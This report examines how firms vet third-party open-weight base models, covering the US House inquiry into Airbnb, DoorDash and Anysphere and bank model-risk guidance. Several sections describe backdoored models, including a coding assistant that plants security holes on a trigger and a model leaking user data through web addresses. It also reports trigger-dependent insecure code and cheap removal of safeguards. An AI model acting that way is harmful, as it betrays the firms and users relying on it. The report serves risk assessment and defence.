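# Enterprise due diligence and model risk management for third-party base models

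## What a firm takes on when it adopts another developer's base model

A base model is a large artificial intelligence model that one organisation, the developer, trains and others adapt for their own uses. A firm that builds a product or an internal tool on it is an adopter. Before relying on the model, an adopter usually carries out some due diligence by questioning the supplier, reading the licence, checking the files, testing the model's behaviour and recording the risks that remain. Firms took most of these practices from software procurement and banking, where the usual problem is a mistake. It is much less clear how far the practices apply to behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model.

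### Base models and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and uses numerical settings called weights to calculate which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. A developer starts with random weights, runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, and repeatedly uses an optimisation procedure to adjust the weights slightly to reduce prediction errors. Further training on worked examples and graded answers teaches the model to follow instructions, write code and decline certain requests.

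Most firms could not pay to train a base model of their own. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models, the computing power behind those models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and a small number of organisations build the frontier systems.

Fine-tuning avoids most of the cost of training a model from scratch. The adopter takes the developer's weights and continues training them on its own much smaller dataset, such as contracts or support tickets. Some methods adjust all the weights, while others keep the original weights fixed and train a small added set called an adapter. Either way, the adopter inherits most of what the developer's training put into the model, including things the adopter never thought to ask about.

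*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes two recent cases. Thomson Reuters built an in-house model, Thomson-1, on a system it had adapted from Qwen, a family of open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. Thomson-1 will handle document-review work that previously ran on Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, a legal technology company, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said that Tenet outperformed both Kimi K3 and leading American systems on complex legal tasks.

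Saving money is a large part of why firms adopt open-weight models. In January 2026, the dating company Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July the annual figure was $10 million, and Tinder has begun sending some user requests to open-weight models. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year. Control over data matters too. In an interview for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI described seeing most interest from regulated industries that need to keep data on their own premises and from businesses with enough traffic for the cost of each request to matter.

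### Hosted access and downloaded weights

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. The adopter sends text to the model, pays for the text it returns, and has a contract covering matters such as data handling and liability. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the same service. Harvey worked this way before Tenet, customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

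A firm using downloaded weights gets them as a set of files, usually from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and runs them on machines it chooses. There is no negotiation, and the only legal instrument is the licence, which may limit commercial use or require attribution. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide from the American law firm Cooley, counts it as a real benefit that prompts and customer data can stay inside the adopter's own systems. But the adopter also becomes responsible for controlling access, monitoring the model, safeguarding against inappropriate content and managing vulnerabilities. It may also have no indemnity, which is a promise from the developer to cover losses if the model produces something infringing, inaccurate or discriminatory.

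A third company can run an open-weight model on its own infrastructure and sell access to it. The adopter then has a contract with the host, but the host did not train the model and may know no more about the training data than the adopter does.

| | Hosted access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Visible, through the developer's service | Visible, in any number, on the adopter's machines |
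| Weights | Hidden | Visible |
| Documentation | Published material, plus whatever the contract secures | Published material only |
| Training data and training code | Hidden | Usually hidden |
| Developer's internal test results | Usually summaries | Usually summaries |
| A fixed version of the model | For as long as the developer keeps it available | For as long as the adopter keeps the files |

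A base model's documentation can be long and still leave out much of what an adopter needs to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. Many of these would matter to an adopter, such as the main sources of training data, whether the developer derived the model from an earlier one, and whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat its risk tests. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall may reflect harder indicators and the new companies in the 2025 edition, though most developers that appeared in both years also scored lower. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. Developers published plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how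 much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

Releasing the weights does not by itself make a developer much more transparent. IBM, which publishes open-weight models, scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the accepted definition of open source requires. Fuller releases exist, and Mozilla describes one from a public consortium in Switzerland that published weights, data and training code together. According to Cooley, the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain duties to document the model and inform those who build on it, but they must still publish a summary of the training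 content.

### Why weights do not read like source code

The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, lists auditability among the attractions of open weights. For ordinary software, auditability means that a reviewer can read the source code, follow the instructions in order, and search for anything suspicious. If a programmer has written a rule that rejects loan applicants from a certain postcode, the postcode is in the code or in a table the code uses, and the reviewer can find it and remove it.

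A model's weights do not contain written rules that a firm can read. In a typical layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing the text so far by a grid of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. A grid that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096 contains 16,777,216 weights, and a model stacks many grids. DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from 2025, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them to process each token (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). If its developer had trained it on thousands of loan decisions that went against one postcode, training would have slightly changed a great many of those weights, which would also be used for other tasks. An engineer could print every weight and still not know that the model had learned to disfavour that postcode.

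Compiled software is a closer comparison, since machine code is also hard to read, but somebody normally has the source code it was compiled from. Weights have no such source, and the developer cannot read them either. The nearest equivalents are the training data and training code, which adopters on both routes usually lack. Even with these, an adopter would know what went into the model but would still have to infer its behaviour.

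Having the weights is still very useful, because an adopter can run as many tests as it likes without the developer watching, record the network's internal activations while the model runs, and compare one copy of a model with another. Researchers can find out what some parts of a network respond to, and their techniques are improving, but these techniques do not yet give a complete list of what a model will do.

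### Accidental flaws, undeclared design choices and backdoors

An accidental flaw is a defect that nobody intended. For example, a contract-review model might cite a termination clause that isn't in the contract, or a recruitment tool might mark down women because it learned from records in which women were marked down. The developer would generally be glad to hear of such a flaw, and may already have looked for it.

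An undeclared design choice is behaviour that the developer deliberately trained into the model without telling adopters. For example, a model might give a government's preferred account of a political event while its documentation doesn't mention the policy. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear, which has been testing Chinese open-weight models, told Kulp that models can carry biases from their creators, but thought political beliefs were unlikely to affect technical work such as choosing which software tool to call. This assumption about how far a bias spreads is plausible, but a firm would have to test it.

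A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a request mentions a certain company, and then leave a security hole in the program. Outsiders, as well as the developer, could plant a backdoor, either by slipping documents into the training data or by uploading an altered copy of the model under a similar name.

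The difference affects what testing can find. If an accidental flaw shows up in 1% of ordinary requests, 300 random test requests have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of exposing it at least once. A backdoor triggered by a phrase that no tester types will not show up no matter how many requests testers send. Undeclared design choices fall in between. They are often easy to see once a tester raises the right subject, but the tester has to think of that subject without any hint from the documentation.

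Tests show what a model does, but not whether anyone intended it. The security hole in the example could be deliberate or could equally come from bad code in the training data, and a refusal to discuss some topic could be policy or a side effect of clumsy safety training. An adopter can sometimes establish that a model does something harmful without learning which class of problem it has found.

### The order of vetting

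A firm that goes through every available check would meet them roughly in this order:

1. The procurement team sends the developer or the host a questionnaire about training data, security and testing, provided there is someone to answer it.
2. Lawyers and engineers read the licence and trace the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models from which the developer derived it.
3. Engineers confirm that the downloaded file is the one the developer published, and scan it for executable code that could run when the model loads.
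4. Testers carry out behavioural red-teaming, in which they give the model adversarial inputs and judge what comes back.
5. Specialists scan the weights, or audit the model in greater depth, for signs of hidden behaviour.
6. Reviewers who did not build the product perform validation, an assessment of whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie.
7. Staff monitor the model in use and repeat the tests when it changes.

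A firm with only hosted access to a model can't run the file check or the weight scan, because it doesn't have the model file. To organise the rest of their review, firms draw on US bank guidance on model risk and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

Few firms are likely to do all seven. Cooley offers its checklist as a minimum, covering the licence, the developer's ownership and jurisdiction, the history of the weights, the choice of hosting, and human review of outputs. The checklist does not include searching the model for planted behaviour.

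### How widely firms use open-weight models

Databricks, a data-platform company, tracks the tokens that customers send through its gateway to AI models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of those tokens rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The sample covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to *IA en entreprise* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026). But Databricks calculates the share only over models it hosts, so the figures exclude whatever customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Databricks also has a commercial interest in hosting models.

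Use of open-weight models also rose on a second gateway with a different customer base. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that their share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, on less than 4% of spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) put the share at 56% by August. But tokens measure volume, so a few heavy users can move the total. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production in June.

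Payment records give a much smaller number. In August, 6.4% of the AI-buying customers of Ramp, which handles company expenses, paid for platforms that offer many models through one account. That was 3.6% of all its customers, according to figures in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp expects the share using open models to be lower, because these platforms also sell closed models. But the measure also misses firms that download weights and run them on their own servers.

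Price explains some of the gap between these figures. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put open models at 19% of enterprise usage but 4% of spending. Menlo is an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. Average prices were about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Menlo findings. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of spending, so the two shares are consistent.

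The same report found that only 10% of AI developers fine-tune models, up from 6% in 2025. Of those, 91% rely on an outside partner, which adds another party for an adopter to vet. A May survey by SlashData and Mozilla found that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones, but only 51% of open-model users had them in production, compared with 63% of closed-model users.

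I read these numbers as a range because a single percentage would be misleading. The share is a small minority of firms by payment records, perhaps an eighth of one gateway's customers, and from a fifth to more than half of tokens, depending on whose traffic one counts.

Chinese developers supply most of the open-weight models in question. In the Menlo data, they received 89% of what American enterprises spent on open models, with 61% going to Moonshot's Kimi and only 3% to Qwen. But Lambert and Brand found that Qwen accounted for 69% of new fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face in February 2026. The spending figure reflects paid use of large models, whereas anyone can upload a fine-tuned version of a small one, and Qwen's lead in downloads comes largely from its small models. Lambert and Brand's count also depends on a tag on each model's page that names its parent, and it leaves out versions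 that firms keep private. Commercial adopters often keep theirs private, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose use of Chinese models Congress has examined.

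## How Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere adopted Chinese open-weight models

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere keep their adapted models private, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from a congressional investigation. On 29 April 2026, two US House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar (Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party) and Andrew Garbarino (Committee on Homeland Security), wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, after one of its founders announced online that the company was using a Chinese model to review code.

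The DoorDash letter was not a subpoena and could not compel an answer, as ComplexDiscovery explained in *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026). All three companies still provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Investigators also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with agencies, companies and academics. On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security published the resulting report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which has about 50 pages and a classified annex.

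### What the three companies run

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The models run on a service provider's infrastructure in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026), a news site's account of the committees' report. By May, Airbnb's customer-service agent could handle 70% of support tickets, according to Lung's *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*. But Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the company mainly used a variety of open-source models, including American ones, so it is unclear how much of that work Qwen does.

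DoorDash has tried many more models. Its engineers have downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company has approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to real use, counting a family only if DoorDash had spent $5,000 or more on running it. That is a low bar for a large company, and the count doesn't show how much DoorDash uses each family. The best-documented use is its code reviewer, which sends simpler tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5.

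Anysphere went further than Airbnb or DoorDash by putting a Chinese model inside a product it sells. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, built on Kimi K2.5. Anysphere continued the base model's original training on more data, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model's attempts at a task score. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Cursor accesses Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership. The public, including Cursor's customers, learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the base model, which also led to a dispute over its licence.

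Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any. As IANS noted, spending figures are therefore a poor guide to the use of Chinese open-weight models. Neither company has a contract that would let it require a Chinese developer to answer questions.

### What the companies checked before approval

Much less is public about how the companies checked these models. DoorDash has described one test, an internal coding benchmark called DashBench. The combination of Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 outperformed DoorDash's setup at the time, which relied on two Anthropic models, and cost less. Such a benchmark is a sensible way to choose a model for code review, and it could show that a model often misses security holes if it contains enough of them. However, it could detect a backdoor only if the test set happened to include the trigger.

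In an April letter to Airbnb, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked whether the company had evaluated the weights before deployment, and whether anyone had independently audited them for backdoors, poisoned parameters, hidden ways of sending data out, or deliberately weakened safeguards. If nobody had, they asked Airbnb to state whether it had discussed the decision internally and to hand over those communications. Anysphere received similar questions.

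The letter to DoorDash was more practical. In it, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked for, among other things:

- the source of each model, and the cryptographic hash used to verify it (a short fingerprint calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file)
- DashBench's methods, including any analysis of whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data
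- tests for unauthorised modification, insecure code, data leaks, misuse of tools and "trigger dependent behavior"
- for each kind of test that DoorDash had not done, whether it had judged the test irrelevant, relied on somebody else's testing, accepted the risk or used another control.

The last request is particularly useful for other adopters because it distinguishes risks that someone considered and accepted from risks that nobody considered. ComplexDiscovery advised companies that decide not to test to document that decision as carefully as they would document testing.

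Even complete answers would have limits. A matching hash would show that DoorDash is running the file Moonshot published and that nobody tampered with it on the way, but the hash would also match if Moonshot had trained a backdoor into the model. A test for trigger-dependent behaviour addresses backdoors directly, but a clean result covers only the triggers tested. If Airbnb reported that an auditor had found no backdoor, the value of that answer would depend on whether the auditor's method could have found one.

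The companies gave their answers to the committees. Press accounts of the report describe the scale of use and the cost of switching, but they don't include any security test results. The companies may well have tested the models extensively, but the public record doesn't show it.

### What self-hosting settles

A company that self-hosts a model runs the downloaded weights on machines it owns or rents, so customer data need not reach the developer. The chairmen's April letter described sending data to a Chinese developer's hosted service as a severe risk, because China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Small pieces of information from many prompts could together reveal business secrets or user data.

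When Qwen runs on American servers, Alibaba does not receive the prompts. The committees accepted in their report that hosting in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Chesky went further, telling Bloomberg that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology and that an open-source model doesn't have access to data.

That is right about Alibaba, but the model in Airbnb's assistant still has to process a guest's message, and any booking details the surrounding software supplies, to write a reply. The weights cannot open a network connection, but the surrounding software can, and many firms let a model's output control that software. If an assistant can fetch web pages, a model trained to put a guest's details into a web address could leak them from an American server to anyone who controls the site at that address.

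The adopter can do a lot about this without knowing what is in the weights. It can block outside connections, restrict which records the model can reach, and require a person to approve important actions. As ComplexDiscovery pointed out, it also has to check the other software it installs, because data can still leave through telemetry (automatic usage reporting) or a badly configured tool even when the weights run locally.

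These controls help less when the harm is in the answer itself. A model summarizing support requests could leave out a guest's complaint about a safety hazard, or a model reviewing code could approve a program with a security hole. In both cases the model would have produced only the kind of text it was supposed to produce, so someone would have to check the text to notice the problem.

A fixed version also helps, since DoorDash can test its copy of Kimi and know that the same weights will be running next month. But any behaviour Moonshot had trained into those weights would also remain.

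By July, the chairmen were drawing much the same distinction. They wrote to DoorDash that control over hosting may reduce some data and supplier risks, but does not establish whether the files came from a trustworthy source or how the model will behave when it has access to source code and tools.

### Evidence for differences that ordinary tests miss

The chairmen wrote in the last of their five findings that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The evidence for this possibility is mixed.

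The chairmen's April letter cited research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's model was significantly more likely to write insecure code when a prompt contained terms politically sensitive in China. According to Bot Mutiny, the November report also cites independent researchers who found this kind of effect in some Chinese models.

An ordinary benchmark could easily miss such an effect. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 20% of normal tasks and in 40% of tasks that mention a sensitive subject. If only one task in 1,000 mentions such a subject, the overall rate is just 20.02%. A tester who compared the same tasks with and without the sensitive terms would probably find the difference quickly.

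This resembles a backdoor in that a particular input changes the model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone wanted the code to be insecure. The chairmen themselves attributed the effect to "ideological conditioning", which would make it an accidental side effect of deliberately training the model to follow Chinese censorship rules.

The chairmen then went beyond this evidence by arguing that Qwen brings identical weaknesses into Airbnb's systems because it is subject to the same Chinese content rules as DeepSeek. Two developers can follow the same rules with different training data and methods, and Airbnb also customised its models. It is reasonable to suspect that Qwen has the same weaknesses, but finding out would require testing Airbnb's version.

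Other evidence in the report is about misuse. NIST and an American AI developer assessed the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and found that it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Weakening its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. These findings matter a great deal to anyone who might be attacked with the model, but they are not evidence that Airbnb's support assistant contains behaviour that Airbnb has failed to find. The same is true of NIST's earlier finding, which the chairmen cited in April, that DeepSeek's model complied with most malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get around safeguards). Standard red-teaming exposed that weakness easily.

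Neither the five headline findings nor the press accounts report that anyone found a backdoor in a Chinese model. In the DoorDash letter, the chairmen wrote that even if Moonshot had obtained capabilities by unauthorised distillation (training on the outputs of another company's model without permission), this would not by itself establish that its weights were compromised. 观察者网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, described American fears of backdoors and "sleeper agents" but added that there was no evidence so far that these were widespread.

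I would not read much into the absence of a reported backdoor, though. The chairmen describe an inquiry based on documents, briefings, meetings and existing research, and do not mention testing the companies' models. Such an inquiry could report a backdoor only if a company, an agency or an outside researcher had already found one.

### What it costs to replace a model

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The company could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

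The difference probably comes from how much the company has built around each model. If a program sends text to a model and gets a short summary back, engineers may only need to point it at another model and check the results. With a fine-tuned model, they have to repeat the training on a new base model. They may also have to rewrite prompts, adjust the software that reads the outputs and run all their tests again. Replacing Kimi would take Anysphere a lot of work because it did so much additional training on that model.

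The chairmen compared the spread of Chinese models to the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argued that models could be harder to trace, since anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Composer 2 supports the point about tracing. DoorDash's estimate supports the rest of the comparison less well, because replacement would take six months for one system and almost no time for most others, which is far less work than a national replacement programme. The estimate also comes from only one company.

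Six months is still a long time to keep using a model after discovering a problem with it. An adopter that finds a backdoor in an embedded model may have to switch off the product or run it with extra restrictions while engineers build a replacement. So it makes sense to estimate the replacement time before approving the model, and perhaps to keep a second model tested and ready. The chairmen said a meaningful evaluation includes the ability to replace a model, and they asked DoorDash for its plans to do so.

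### The companies' reasons and the politics of the inquiry

The companies chose these models for ordinary business reasons. Chesky called Qwen "fast and cheap", and DoorDash reported better results from its code reviewer at lower cost. Anysphere had few obvious alternatives. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* (2026) reports that Western developers offered few strong open models in March 2026, as Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed and the largest of them was still unreleased. Kimi K2.5 performed well, and its licence permitted commercial use.

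The chairmen largely accept this account. Their second finding is that the United States lacks an open-weight model that competes at the price and performance the market demands. The House Committee on Homeland Security wrote in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that one aim of the inquiry is to make sure American companies don't have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

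Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, defended the use of such models more generally at a conference in May. He argued that, with the right licence, an open-source model's origin should matter less because its community of users would notice if something was wrong. The three cases provide some support for this. An outside developer identified the model behind Composer 2, and outside researchers found the effect of political terms on DeepSeek's code. But users can notice only behaviour they encounter, so even a very large community could miss a backdoor with an obscure trigger.

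The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) is also a political document. Moolenaar and Garbarino, both Republicans, released it under their own names. The senior Democrats on the two committees received copies of the letters to Airbnb and DoorDash but did not sign them. The April letter to Airbnb said that firms adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", a far stronger claim than the cited test results could support.

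Concern about the models is bipartisan. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the select committee, has separately pressed the administration on whether it will test future Chinese models for propaganda and how it will measure their security risks (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

Several Chinese commentators said the chairmen were using national security as a pretext to protect American AI companies from cheaper competition, according to *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. One of them, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies, stressed that companies can download and host open-weight models themselves. The protectionist motive is plausible, given how much of the report is about market share and building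 an American alternative. But self-hosting addresses only the concern about customer data, not the concern about behaviour in the weights, and the chairmen's questions about testing would be just as useful even if their motives were protectionist.

### Recommendations that would affect adopters

The report makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law. Several would change what adopters have to do. The chairmen want a standard for recording a model's provenance and an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product uses. They also want to bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with a narrow process for exceptions, from federal systems and contract work. They call for systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

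Under the ban, a federal contractor's eligibility for government work would depend on the lineage of the models it uses, so it would have to check the models inside the tools it buys as well as those it downloads. A contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 in the first days after its release could have broken such a rule without knowing it. Ordinary consumer uses such as Airbnb's support assistant appear to fall outside the proposed bans.

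Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects that without outside pressure, companies and utilities will, as always, ignore security problems in exchange for a lower initial cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The recommended provenance records would make such neglect easier to see, since a buyer could at least find out which model it was getting.

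A model's country of origin doesn't establish how it behaves, so a ban based on country would exclude a harmless Chinese model and allow an American one that somebody had tampered with. Of the measures described here, only systematic evaluation would involve examining what the models do, and how useful it was for finding backdoors would depend on whether the evaluators looked for behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions.

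## US bank guidance on model risk, applied to a base model

The House committee chairmen called for systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Large American banks already evaluate their important models this way, wherever the models come from. They use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much a portfolio could lose in a bad month, and to flag payments that look like money laundering. They buy some of these models from vendors who keep the workings secret. Model risk management is the set of practices that banks and their supervisors developed to catch faults in such models and limit the damage.

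### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models of every kind. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. Banks were using more models at the time, partly because of new rules on how much capital they had to hold, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the 2011 guidance with its replacement. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted SR 11-7 in 2017.

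SR 11-7 defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include expert opinion, but the output had to be a number. A typical example is a scorecard that uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate a 3% probability of default.

The central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching the scorecard would not be independent enough. SR 11-7 suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

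Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the design and the evidence behind it. If the developer built the scorecard on loans from years of low unemployment, for example, the validator would ask why anyone should trust it in a recession.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check whether the model still suits current conditions, such as whether this year's applicants resemble the people in the original data.
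- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares the model's estimates with what happened. If 1,000 borrowers each had an estimated 3% probability of default, about 30 should default. If 60 did, the scorecard would probably need rebuilding.

Under the guidance, banks were also to review each model at least once a year, and boards or their delegates were to approve the policies annually. For a vendor's model, a bank was to obtain evidence of how the vendor developed it, validate it independently and have a plan in case the vendor's service failed. Fifteen years later, the chairmen asked DoorDash about similar things.

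### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter and looser guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and at the same time withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a method has to be "complex" to count as a model. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic no longer counts, and neither does rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

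The guidance no longer includes a fixed annual review. Banks decide how closely to examine a model based on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much the model's output affects business decisions) and purpose (what the bank uses the model for). A scorecard used for $10 billion of mortgages has high exposure. A small model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement could still be material because of its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and notice if its use grows.

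The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks that rely on many complex models. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance, it set its own threshold at $1 billion.

The new guidance isn't binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The 2011 guidance was formally non-binding too, but Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it.

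Under the section on vendor models, a bank may never see a vendor's code, data or methodology, but it should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes, which would be sensible steps after fine-tuning. The agencies dropped the explicit call for a contingency plan, but DoorDash's estimate that replacing one embedded model would take up to six months is a good reason to have one.

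A footnote in the guidance excludes most uses of a base model. It leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions through software tools, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies left banks to choose controls for these systems using their general risk management and governance practices. AI that is neither generative nor agentic stays in scope.

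This puts the boundary in an odd place for base models. A base model that a bank fine-tunes to write summaries is outside the guidance. If the bank instead replaced the final layer so that the model gave a probability of default, the result would arguably be non-generative and inside the guidance. The two models could share nearly all their weights, including any that carry a backdoor.

In April the OCC also wrote that the agencies planned "in the near future" to issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on model risk and banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. In September they and the credit union regulator asked for comments on proposed third-party risk management guidance, which affects adopters but covers suppliers in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

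### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC noted that the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is therefore more applicable to generative or agentic models.

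The OCC's supervisory framework for banks' use of super intelligence has sixteen components, one of which extends model risk management. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the established principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its reviews to the consequences of failure, how often the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how far it relies on third-party or continuously updated models.

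A bank may record provenance in its inventory of AI systems, and may use it as one factor in rating the risk of a particular use, along with how sensitive the data is and whether staff can reverse a decision. The framework's "assurance" components, which include third-party risk and testing, concern evidence that the controls keep working. How much a bank tests, and how independently, may depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring for these rare events is the part of the framework most relevant to backdoors.

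The OCC based the strength of controls more on consequences than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

The OCC's framework for examiners does not set expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC said banks need not use the framework to assess themselves and that it contains no enforceable standards. Banks will probably still read it closely to learn what an examiner might ask.

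### A credit-file summariser: inventory and materiality

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets lends to medium-sized companies. Each borrower's file contains about 200 pages of accounts, tax returns, loan agreements, correspondence and earlier reviews, and credit officers go through 20,000 files a year. The bank wants a model to write a two-page summary of each file. It downloads an open-weight model whose developer has published a technical report but not the training data, and fine-tunes it on 5,000 old files paired with summaries the bank's analysts wrote.

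The April guidance doesn't cover this model because the model is generative. SR 11-7 would also have been an awkward fit, since the model's output is a summary, not a quantitative estimate. The bank can still apply the same principles, and its risk team decides to do so.

The team starts with the inventory, where it can record the model's source, version, licence, file hash and declared parent model, along with the 5,000 files used for fine-tuning, the person responsible and the permitted use. It can't record which documents the developer trained on or whether they included another model's outputs. Writing "unknown" in those fields makes sense, because a later reader could take a blank to mean that nobody had asked.

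The inventory also helps the bank spot shared dependencies. The April guidance advises banks to consider risk across models that rely on common data or methods. If the bank's complaints tool and coding assistant use the same base model as the summariser, one undiscovered behaviour could affect all three, even if a different team approved each one.

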